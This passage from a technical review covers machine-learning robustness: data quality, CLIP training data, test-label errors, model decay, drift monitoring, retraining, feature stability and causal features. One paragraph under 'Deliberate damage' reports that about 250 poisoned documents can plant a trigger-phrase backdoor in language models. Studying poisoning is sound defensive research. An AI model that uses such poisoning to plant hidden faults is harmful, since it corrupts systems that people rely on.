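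Maurino reports that some faults in the training data improve performance. Inserting 50% duplicate rows raised the F1 of linear discriminant analysis from 0.83 to 0.97. Maurino suggests that mild disturbances can prevent overfitting. This explanation is hard to accept for duplicates, because random copies add no information, and Budach and colleagues found that duplicates made little difference except in small datasets. Missing values, outliers and random noise also raised the same model's average score, to between 0.88 and 0.93. Since such unrelated faults brought similar gains, the clean run may have differed from the others in some other way. The evidence that wrong labels do harm is more reliable, because the harm also appears when the runs with 30% and 50% wrong labels are compared with each other, without the clean run.

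### Which images, and how many

A training set with accurate labels can still produce a fragile model. Zech and colleagues trained a model on data from two hospitals and made it perform worse at a third just by changing how common pneumonia was in the data from each of the two.

The best-known evidence that the composition of the training data can also improve robustness comes from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, its composition, the captions, the text prompts used in testing and the loss function.

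To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on this text and others on the class labels of the same images. Both groups showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

They then did the reverse, keeping a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images and removing nearly all the language. Their model learned first from the images alone, then from class names that a simple search had found in some of the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.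 Dataset size was not the cause either, because earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments establish that the choice of images matters. Diversity is a plausible reason but a less certain one, since two image collections differ in many ways. The models in these experiments also had low accuracy, a limitation that *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out.

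In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six web sources and found that none was best for every shift. Images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Images from Wikipedia, which are carefully curated, did not necessarily do better than images from sources with little filtering. A single score for data quality would therefore hide how much a source's usefulness depends on the shift.

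Training on a mix of two data sources gave effective robustness between the values for the two sources alone, rather than combining their strengths. This happened with 15 million examples drawn equally from Flickr and LAION, a collection gathered from web pages. Using all 30 million examples from both sources gave the same effective robustness as the smaller mix.

Adding data from a poorer source can lower effective robustness but may still raise accuracy. Suppose that models trained on source A with 40% accuracy on ImageNet reach 30% on sketches, and that after the data are doubled by adding source B, models with 40% on ImageNet reach only 25% on sketches. If the extra data raise a model's ImageNet accuracy from 40% to 44%, and its accuracy on sketches is then 28%, the model has become worse on sketches. If they raise its ImageNet accuracy to 50% and its accuracy on sketches to 33%, the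 addition was worthwhile, although the model still has less effective robustness than a model trained only on source A with the same ImageNet accuracy.

A developer can estimate how combining two data sources will affect robustness before training a model on both. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave nearly the same linear trend between accuracy on standard and shifted test data as one model trained on both. Selecting data can also work better than adding more. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to filter a noisy source, and new models trained on the filtered data were more robust to some shifts.

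### Wrong labels in the test data

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines wrong labels in the test data of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose label disagreed with a model's confident prediction, and five people judged each flagged example selected for checking. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. Reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet images, or 6%. Experts then examined images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems in 16% of them, which suggests that the true figure is near 20%.

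Later checks found similar problems in tests of language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, contain an error.

Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole. But on the 1,428 images for which people agreed on a different label, scoring by the corrected labels nearly reversed the order. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. The method may have contributed to the result, because the proposed corrections for ImageNet came from a ResNet-50, which could favour networks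 of the same family.

An invented example shows how 4% of wrong labels can reverse a ranking. A test set has 1,000 X-rays, of which 40 show an old scar that the labellers took for pneumonia. Model A has learned the same mistake from its training data, and model B has not:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 960 correctly labelled images | 880 | 900 |
| Truly right on the 40 scars | 0 | 40 |
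| Accuracy by the given labels | 92% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 88% | 94% |

A hospital that trusted the test would choose model A, which is worse on both groups of images. If 4% of the images had instead been mislabelled at random, model A would score about 85% and model B about 90.5%. Both scores would be too low, but model B would still correctly rank first.

Wrong test labels can also create an apparent performance deviation where there is none. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients at each of two hospitals, but 1% of the test labels are wrong at the first and 6% at the second, at random. Its measured accuracy is 89.2% at the first and 85.2% at the second. With a tolerance of three points, the model fails the robustness test even though it works equally well at both hospitals. In X-ray collections labelled by software, label errors may account for part of any measured drop.

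Preparing the test data differently from the training data can mislead developers about how well a model performs. Nevin et al. (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, fitted more than 6,000 regression models and found that such mismatches changed measured performance, sometimes improving it, and could change which model a developer would choose.

### Deliberate damage

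In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data to make the model learn something that serves the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, is an early statement of the problem. A model's tolerance for random label noise is little evidence that it can withstand poisoning, because an attacker chooses which data to alter.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 altered documents were enough to give language models a hidden fault. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had more than 20 times as much clean training data. For that model, the altered documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Adding clean data therefore did not dilute the damage, although one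 would expect it to dilute the effect of random errors. The main fault they studied was simple, producing gibberish after a certain phrase, and the result may not carry over to more complex behaviour or to much larger models.

Woods recommends a "golden dataset", a validated set of cases whose sources and expected behaviour are known. It can reveal general damage, but it would miss a fault that appears only under a condition absent from its cases.

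### Cause or part of the meaning

Doyle and colleagues do not explain how data quality is related to robustness. In Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition, data quality can be the modifier. For example, one could claim that a model's F1 falls by at most 0.05 when up to 20% of its training labels are wrong. This is a claim of robustness to poor data, and Maurino and Budach and colleagues tested claims of this sort. In the CLIP experiments, however, the modifier is the change from photographs to sketches, and the training data affect how well the model performs under that change.

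Data quality is distinct from robustness, whether robustness means generalisation beyond the training data or stable performance. A model trained on accurate labels can still fail at a new hospital, and training on incomplete records can make a model more robust to missing inputs. The quality of the test data affects only whether a measurement of robustness can be trusted.

Coverage is the hardest part of data quality to relate to robustness. If developers add X-rays from every hospital that will use the model, its performance there may improve greatly, but those hospitals no longer lie beyond the training data. This removes the shift, which is often the better solution, but doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital they left out. Researchers can test whether good data make models robust only if they measure data quality first, for instance by counting wrong labels, missing values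 and absent groups of patients, because it would be circular to call data good whenever the models trained on them turn out to be robust.

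## How models decay after deployment

Even a model trained on X-rays from every hospital that will use it can decay, because it usually stays fixed after deployment while patients, equipment and record-keeping change. Model decay is therefore a performance deviation with time as the modifier. The reference is the model's performance when it went into use, and the changed conditions are those of a later month or year.

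### Changes in inputs, in answers and in behaviour

Sometimes only the inputs change. In 2015, American hospitals switched to a new version of the international diagnostic codes. Models that used counts of diagnoses in patients' records then received different counts for similar patients. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify such a switch as covariate shift, but add that new codes can also change how researchers define the outcome.

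Concept drift is concept change over time, meaning that the same input gets a new right answer. Before 1 January 2025, a German tenant had to object to a notice of termination in a signed letter. Since then, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes this case among 312 questions on German statutes. Language models that answered from memory did badly when the law had changed after their training. They did much better when given the version in force on the date of the events. The change in the law is concept drift only if the question omits the date. If the question includes it, the rule connecting questions to answers has not changed, and a question about 2025 is just unlike the training data.

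A model can also cause the change itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest when a model predicts a high risk of default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further.

The data now follow a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model's parameters, θ. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented figures, shows the effect of retraining. In a group of risky borrowers, 70% default if the bank treats everyone alike. The default rate rises by two percentage points for every ten points by which the predicted risk exceeds 50%. The first model predicts 70%, the bank acts on this, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual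 default rates converge to 75%. They call the model that predicts 75% performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate. In this example, a model that predicts an 83% default rate has a lower average squared error, even though only 77% of borrowers default, because its prediction makes the outcome more certain. It also leaves the borrowers worse off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable.

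Repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the model's predictions change the data only slightly. If they change the data a lot, retraining may never converge. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and fill it whenever the app predicts clear traffic. If the app is retrained on each day's traffic, it will alternate between the two predictions and be wrong every time.

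Some predictions are meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of performative prediction, gives the example of a timely medical prediction that helps doctors prevent a condition. If the doctors succeed, the patients the model flagged stay healthy and the model's measured precision falls, although its warnings were useful.

### Vela and colleagues' test of 128 model–dataset pairs

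Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure decay broadly in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They tested ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year before a randomly chosen date and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They divided its squared error at the later date by its squared error at the time of training.

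Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. Some models declined gradually, while others failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. In some cases, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad deployments widened. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while ridge regression stayed accurate.

It is hard to tell from the 91% figure how serious decay usually is, because it covers everything from mild to explosive decay, and Vela and colleagues give no count for each pattern. A relative error can also make decay look worse than it is. If a model at first accounts for 90% of the variation in the outcome, doubling its squared error reduces this to 80%, but if it starts at 70%, the same doubling reduces it to 40%. Each model also learned from a single year of data, and some might have lasted longer if trained on a longer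 history. The random forests and boosted trees were at a further disadvantage with share prices, because they cannot predict a price much above the highest in their training data.

The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the distribution of the data it receives, so it cannot rise unless that distribution changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that decay is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, but the relation between inputs and outcome could still have changed. Their results do support the weaker conclusion that the size of a visible drift is a poor guide to how much performance falls.

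### Recent evidence from hospitals and other fields

Later studies range from almost no decay to complete failure. The table compares models trained on older and newer data, tested on the same later period:

| Prediction | AUC, older training data | AUC, newer training data |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, tested on 2020 | 0.824 (data up to 2015) | 0.888 (data up to 2019) |
| Death in intensive care, tested on 2018 | 0.852 (data from 2008) | 0.878 (data from 2017) |
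| Callers hanging up, tested after staffing changes | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

The first row comes from Xiong and colleagues, who used records from a large Boston hospital system. They measure ageing as the share of a fresh model's advantage over chance that an older model has lost, calculated as (AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5). Models trained on all data available at the time lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. Models trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight years. Xiong and colleagues reduced the eight-year loss to 7.7% with a method that prepares models for the worst plausible mixture of past and present patterns. A more cautious method lost only 5.2%, but its models were the least accurate when fresh, so this is another case of performance that is stable but low.

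In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, training on data nine years older lowered the model's AUC by less than 0.03, and the best training year was 2013, not the most recent. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, by contrast, the old model's AUC was below 0.5, which means it tended to rank callers in the wrong order. Changes in staffing and skills had altered the relation between its inputs and the outcome. Adding operational data to the inputs raised the AUC of one model trained on the old period to 0.715, so the apparent concept drift was partly a change in factors missing from the original inputs.

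Models that are more accurate at training time can lose more accuracy after deployment. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks to classify American school portraits by sex, using pictures up to a given year, and tested them on later ones. Convolutional networks fell from about 93% accuracy on the training period to 79% on later years, while a simple network fell from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti advise against choosing a model by its accuracy at training time alone, but the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later portraits on average, and lost their advantage only when the portraits were taken very long after the training period. When sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about three percentage points.

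### Language models and events after their training data end

A language model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's knowledge actually extends, using 200 questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They test whether accuracy declines across these months and, if it does, fit a curve with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau. The date at which the curve reaches the low plateau differs between models and can be estimated more precisely for some than for others.

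Forecasts can also worsen suddenly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measures them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff four months later. On average, models scored 0.11 on questions from before their cutoff and 0.24 on later ones, while human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243. The models' scores rose because they had already known many of the earlier answers, not because they had become worse at forecasting. Without that knowledge, they did about as well as people.

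This may be why *FOReCAst* (2025) found no systematic decline as events moved further beyond the cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) found a smoother decline in older models on questions generated from daily news. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it. Most of the models declined even when they had the article containing the answer, which missing knowledge cannot explain.

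Whether a decline appears also depends on the type of question. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, but a decline appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-gap questions.

None of these studies measures how often decay is gradual, sudden or absent in a representative sample of deployed models. Vela and colleagues' result implies that decay was absent in 9% of their pairs, but they selected the datasets. In the later studies, decay was fairly gradual for suicide risk and portraits, sudden at the call centre and at some language models' cutoffs, and slight in intensive care.

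### Monitoring a deployed model

An organisation that wants to detect decay can proceed as follows:

1. Establish the reference performance by training on older data and testing on the most recent. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for analysing dataset shift, warns that random splits can overestimate robustness because they mix old and recent cases.
2. Track what is available immediately. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it can check at once for missing values, changes in the distribution of each input (for example with the population stability index) and changes in the average predicted risk.
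3. Measure performance as the answers arrive, grouping cases by the date of the prediction. The first answers can mislead, since a bank learns of early defaults long before it knows who has repaid in full.
4. Set a threshold for the alarm, and decide how many cases to average over.
5. Look for the cause before acting. A broken data feed needs repair, not a new model.

The threshold for an error-rate alarm has to suit the number of predictions the alarm averages over. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of 10,000 cases in which the right answers changed halfway through. One alarm went off when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%. Before the change, the error rate averaged 23.8%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between set-ups. The error rate over 200 predictions varies more than that. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is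 √(0.238 × 0.762 / 200), or about 3 points, so roughly one batch of 200 in seven would exceed the threshold by chance. Averaging over 1,600 predictions would make this very rare, but the alarm would respond more slowly to a real change.

Monitoring a model's inputs doesn't require waiting for the true outcomes, but it can miss failures. Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so no test of the inputs can detect it. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, neither the six inputs nor the share of affected patients differed significantly between the original group and a later one, yet the predicted risks for the later group were too high on average and too extreme. The later group had only 152 patients, so the tests could also have missed moderate changes in the inputs.

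Input alarms also go off when the model's performance has not dropped. Dasari examined a dataset of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly between the first and second half, but performance did not consistently fall. With so many transactions, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, and a real shift may affect features that matter little to the prediction.

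### Recalibration and retraining

The simplest repair is recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without changing how it weighs its inputs. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative weights of the inputs remain valid, so re-estimating the baseline risk is enough. In structural drift, the weights are out of date, so only refitting the model helps. The registry model showed level drift. In the last fifth of the data, it predicted too many deaths but still ranked patients well, even though many individual risk factors had changed in importance. Adjusting the baseline would not have helped the call-centre model, because doing so leaves the ranking unchanged.

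When recalibration is not enough, the organisation has to decide when to retrain. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining on an alarm, allowing 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. One alarm used the error threshold described above. The other, called ADWIN, compares older and newer errors and goes off when the difference is too large to be due to chance. The table gives average accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

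| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up most of its retrainings on false alarms before the change, and ADWIN often missed gradual change. When retraining was slow, the error threshold's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delay left less time for false alarms. The comparison is therefore partly between a schedule and a badly set threshold. It also assumes that the right answers arrive immediately. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that when answers arrived late, a policy that learned when to update did better than simple rules, including a schedule that updated equally often.

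If a model decays gradually, a simple calculation gives an estimate of how often to retrain it. Suppose retraining costs *c* and fully restores the model, and the monthly cost of extra errors then grows by *a* each month. Retraining every *T* months costs an average of *c*/*T* + *aT*/2 per month, which is lowest at *T* = √(2*c*/*a*). If *c* is €18,000 and *a* is €1,000, the best interval is six months. The calculation leaves out the risk of deploying a new model, which *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) includes among the costs.

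Retraining can make a model less accurate. In Dasari's tests with loan data, a linear model that learned from every new case was 71.5% accurate. When it was also replaced on a schedule by a model trained on a small recent sample, accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.2%. But updating after every case can also produce large errors. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) reports tests of a neural network on motion-capture data in which the average squared error was 413 with incremental updates, compared with 9.9 after retraining on 128 new observations, 23.9 with 512 and 11.0 with 2,048. Where predictions influence outcomes, as in the traffic example, retraining can keep a model permanently wrong.

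### Lack of robustness or an expired claim

A model that was accurate when its training data was collected but fails three years later was arguably never robust, because models are deployed to make predictions about the future. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about testing: random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and only time-ordered splits measure what matters in deployment. Woods and the glossary by Doyle and colleagues both connect decay with robustness. Models trained on the same data decay at different rates, so changes in the world cannot be the only cause.

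Freiesleben and Grote's definition leads to the opposite answer, because it limits a claim of robustness to a stated range of changes. If that range did not include later years, a model's failure in those years does not refute the claim. The German tenancy rule is a clear example, because a model that accepted objections by email in 2024 would have been wrong at the time.

If another model trained on the same data could have kept working, the model that failed lacked robustness. This was true of the neural network that failed while ridge regression stayed accurate. If no model trained on that data could have kept working, it makes more sense to say that the claim had expired. Many cases are hard to classify because nobody has tried all the alternatives.

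A developer can avoid much of this dispute by including a period in the claim, for example that the AUC will fall by no more than 0.03 within two years of training. Developers can check whether such a claim would have held in the past by testing older models on later data. Time is an unusual modifier because nobody can set the year and observe the result. It stands in for new codes, laws, staff and habits, so anyone making the claim is also forecasting which of these will change. Xiong and colleagues assume in their method that future changes will broadly resemble past ones, and they acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would require other strategies.

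## Stability of features

Woods lists feature stability among the things to watch in a model. A feature can be unstable in three ways: its values may become more or less common, a different training sample may lead developers to select a different feature, or its relationship with the answer may change. Each kind of instability needs its own measurement, and not all of them affect a deployed model's performance.

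### How common each value is

Banks that predict loan defaults often check their features with the population stability index. Suppose a feature's possible values had shares *q*ⱼ when the bank built its model and have shares *P*ⱼ now. The index is

PSI = Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*P*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 50% to 70%, the population stability index for this feature is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change.

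These levels ignore the number of applicants and the number of groups, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. With ten equally common groups and only 100 new applicants, sampling error alone pushes the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. The index is also infinite if a value appears that was absent before. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, flag even trivial changes when the sample is large. In a sample of 100,000, a change from 50% to 50.5% men is highly significant, although the index is only 0.0001.

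Even a precise index does not measure the effect on predictions. In the invented cases below, the feature divides people into two groups:

| Change | Index | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group grows from 10% to 50%. The model is right about 90% of people in both groups. | 0.88 | 90% | 90% |
| One group grows from 10% to 50%. The model is right about 50% of people in it and 99% of the others. | 0.88 | 94.1% | 74.5% |
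| The groups stay at 50% each. The model predicts from the feature alone, which used to match the answer in 90% of cases and now matches it in 10%. | 0 | 90% | 10% |

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resembles the last case. An object's colour matched its label in 98% of the training examples and 2% of the test examples. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14% on the test data, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. If the two labels are equally common, each colour is as common in the test data as in training, so the index for colour is zero.

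The index also cannot show whether the applicants have changed or only the way they are measured. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to each record. A model that treats more than two recent enquiries as a warning sign then rates more people as risky, though nobody's risk has changed. Medical images have a similar problem. The review by Balendran and colleagues includes research on whether features calculated from ultrasound images stay the same under different contrast settings. If they don't, a new setting can change a patient's features even when the patient hasn't changed.

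### Whether developers would select the same features again

A genetic study may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. Researchers then select a short list of genes, called a signature, to predict a disease or its course. Selection stability is the degree to which different training samples from the same source produce the same list. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) notes that instability is most noticeable when samples are small and have many features, as is common in biomedicine, and that it makes feature rankings unreliable for clinical use.

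The simplest score is the share of genes that two signatures have in common. *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability* (2011) calculates it for pairs of samples that share 80% of their patients, for pairs that share none, and for separate datasets. But some overlap arises by chance. Two random lists of ten share five features on average if there are 20 candidates, and almost none if there are 1,000. A measure that Nogueira and colleagues proposed in 2018 corrects for this:

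stability = 1 − [(1/*d*) Σ *s*ᵢ²] / [(*k*/*d*)(1 − *k*/*d*)].

Here *d* is the number of candidate features and *k* is the average number selected per list. Feature *i* gets a 1 for each list that includes it and a 0 for each list that doesn't, and *s*ᵢ² is the variance of these values. According to *FSDEM* (2024), the best score is 1 and random selection scores 0. Two lists of ten features with five in common score 0 if there were 20 candidates and 0.49 if there were 1,000.

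Correlated features can lower the score without harming prediction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 genes are informative and form ten groups of five nearly identical genes. A good method selects one gene from each group, but small differences between samples determine which one. Two signatures then share two genes on average and score 0.19, although they contain the same information and predict equally well. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) criticises most scores for counting such swaps like any other disagreement.

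Correlation doesn't explain all the disagreement in real data. *Analysis of ensemble feature selection for correlated high-dimensional RNA-Seq cancer data* (2020) compared 150 selections, each made with a different part of the data left out. The most stable method, a simple statistical test, had an agreement score between 0.7 and 0.8. Adding the genes most closely correlated with the selected ones usually increased agreement, but only slightly.

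A high stability score does not show that a method predicts well, since a method that always selects the first ten genes in the file scores 1. The features of a finished model are fixed, so a low score matters mainly as a warning that the model may fail on data from elsewhere. For example, two nearly identical genes may be interchangeable in the training data, but if another laboratory measures one of them badly, only signatures that use the other will still work there.

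### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious feature, helps predict the answer in the training data but has no dependable link with it elsewhere. In the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, for example, pneumonia labels were much more common at one training hospital than at the other, so a model could lower its training loss by recognising the hospital from markings on the images. At a third hospital, where every image has the same markings, they cannot separate ill patients from healthy ones, and a model that relies on them instead of on the lungs performs worse.

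A stronger shortcut can raise a model's test score while lowering its performance in use. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which most trucks had the same colour. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but a standard detection score on unbiased images fell by 21%.

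Models also learn shortcuts from tables of clinical data. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) reports a model that appeared to distinguish patients with an injury from those without. It relied largely on which measurements were missing from the records, because these differed between the two groups. It therefore detected how staff had collected the data rather than who was at risk.

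### The argument for causal features

Peters and colleagues (2016) and Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) developed methods that look for features whose link with the answer holds in every setting. The argument for preferring the causes of the answer runs as follows:

1. A mechanism produces the answer from its direct causes.
2. This mechanism is the same in every setting. Settings differ because other things change, including how common each cause is.
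3. The available features include all the direct causes.
4. The probability of each answer, given the direct causes, is therefore the same everywhere. Other features, such as a hospital's markings or the effects of a disease, carry no such guarantee.
5. If the other features may change without limit, a model that uses only the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error.

Performance can change even if every premise is true. In the second row of the table above, accuracy falls by almost 20 points because the group that is hard to predict has grown, even though the link between group and answer could be constant.

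Invariant causal prediction, by Peters and colleagues, tests many sets of features. It accepts a set if the relation between those features and the answer appears the same in all training settings, and keeps only the features that belong to every accepted set. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, is meant for images and other data without ready-made features. It learns a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training setting. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), directly penalises performance deviation, measured as variation in the loss between training settings.

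### Tests in new settings

These methods have a mixed record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images from several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best results.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features by what research suggests about cause and effect. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They then trained models on each set of features and tested the models on a new population, such as another group of patients.

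In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original setting and the new one. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of models that used only causal features. Using only causal features led to a smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks where some features were clearly effects of the outcome being predicted, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting. IRM, REx and similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

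The causal models had few features to use. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt were confident of only five causes among 7,491 features. They doubt that the theory's premises hold in such data, though they do not dispute the theory itself, and they place the burden of proof on its supporters.

### Replies to the evidence

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the tasks and found that many features classed as causal had the least stable links with the answer. In the income data, these included place of birth and race. The links for many non-causal features hardly changed. Either some features were misclassified or unmeasured factors affected the links, so the comparison did not test the theory under its own assumptions. But a developer would face the same uncertainty when choosing features.

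They also constructed a case in which dropping features helps. In a simplified version, the answer is *y* = *x* + *s* × *r* + noise, where *x*, *r* and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The link between *r* and the answer has strength *s*, which is 1 in training. A model with both features learns to predict *x* + *r*, and its average squared error in a new setting is 1 + (1 − *s*)². A model that uses only *x* has an error of 1 + *s*²:

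| Strength of the link in the new setting | Error with both features | Error with *x* only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no link) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping *r* helps only if its link loses more than half its strength. (Machlanski and colleagues call *r* non-causal, but the formula makes it contribute to the answer, so the example is really about unstable links, whatever their cause.)

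In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most test collections contain no harmful change in spurious links. If these links did break, the most accurate models on the original data would not also be the most accurate on the new data, yet they usually are. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that average accuracy can hide the harm. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of a test collection, in which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. Searching for such subsets will turn up some by chance, though the ones they found were coherent in content.

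Specialised training methods can greatly improve accuracy when researchers deliberately break a spurious link, but many don't. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method, which uses some unlabelled data from the new setting, raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds and by 49.5% on pictures of faces. Most of the competing methods gained little, and some did worse than ordinary training. When *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) tested methods on data with a reversed link, IRM reached 21.5% accuracy, ordinary training 21.1%, and the paper's own method 59.9%.

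Models that use all features may also do better because some causes are unmeasured. Suppose a hospital does not record smoking. Yellow fingers do not cause lung disease, but they help a model account for smoking, so removing them as non-causal makes its predictions worse. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) proves that invariant features alone are not enough when a hidden factor affects both the features and the answer, and differs between settings. In the paper's simulation, the answer rose with a feature within every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that the answer fell as the feature rose. IRM and REx made much the same mistake.

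Reddy and colleagues presented these accuracies in 2026, using Nastl and Hardt's classification of features:

| Method | All features, original setting | All features, new setting | Causal features, original setting | Causal features, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
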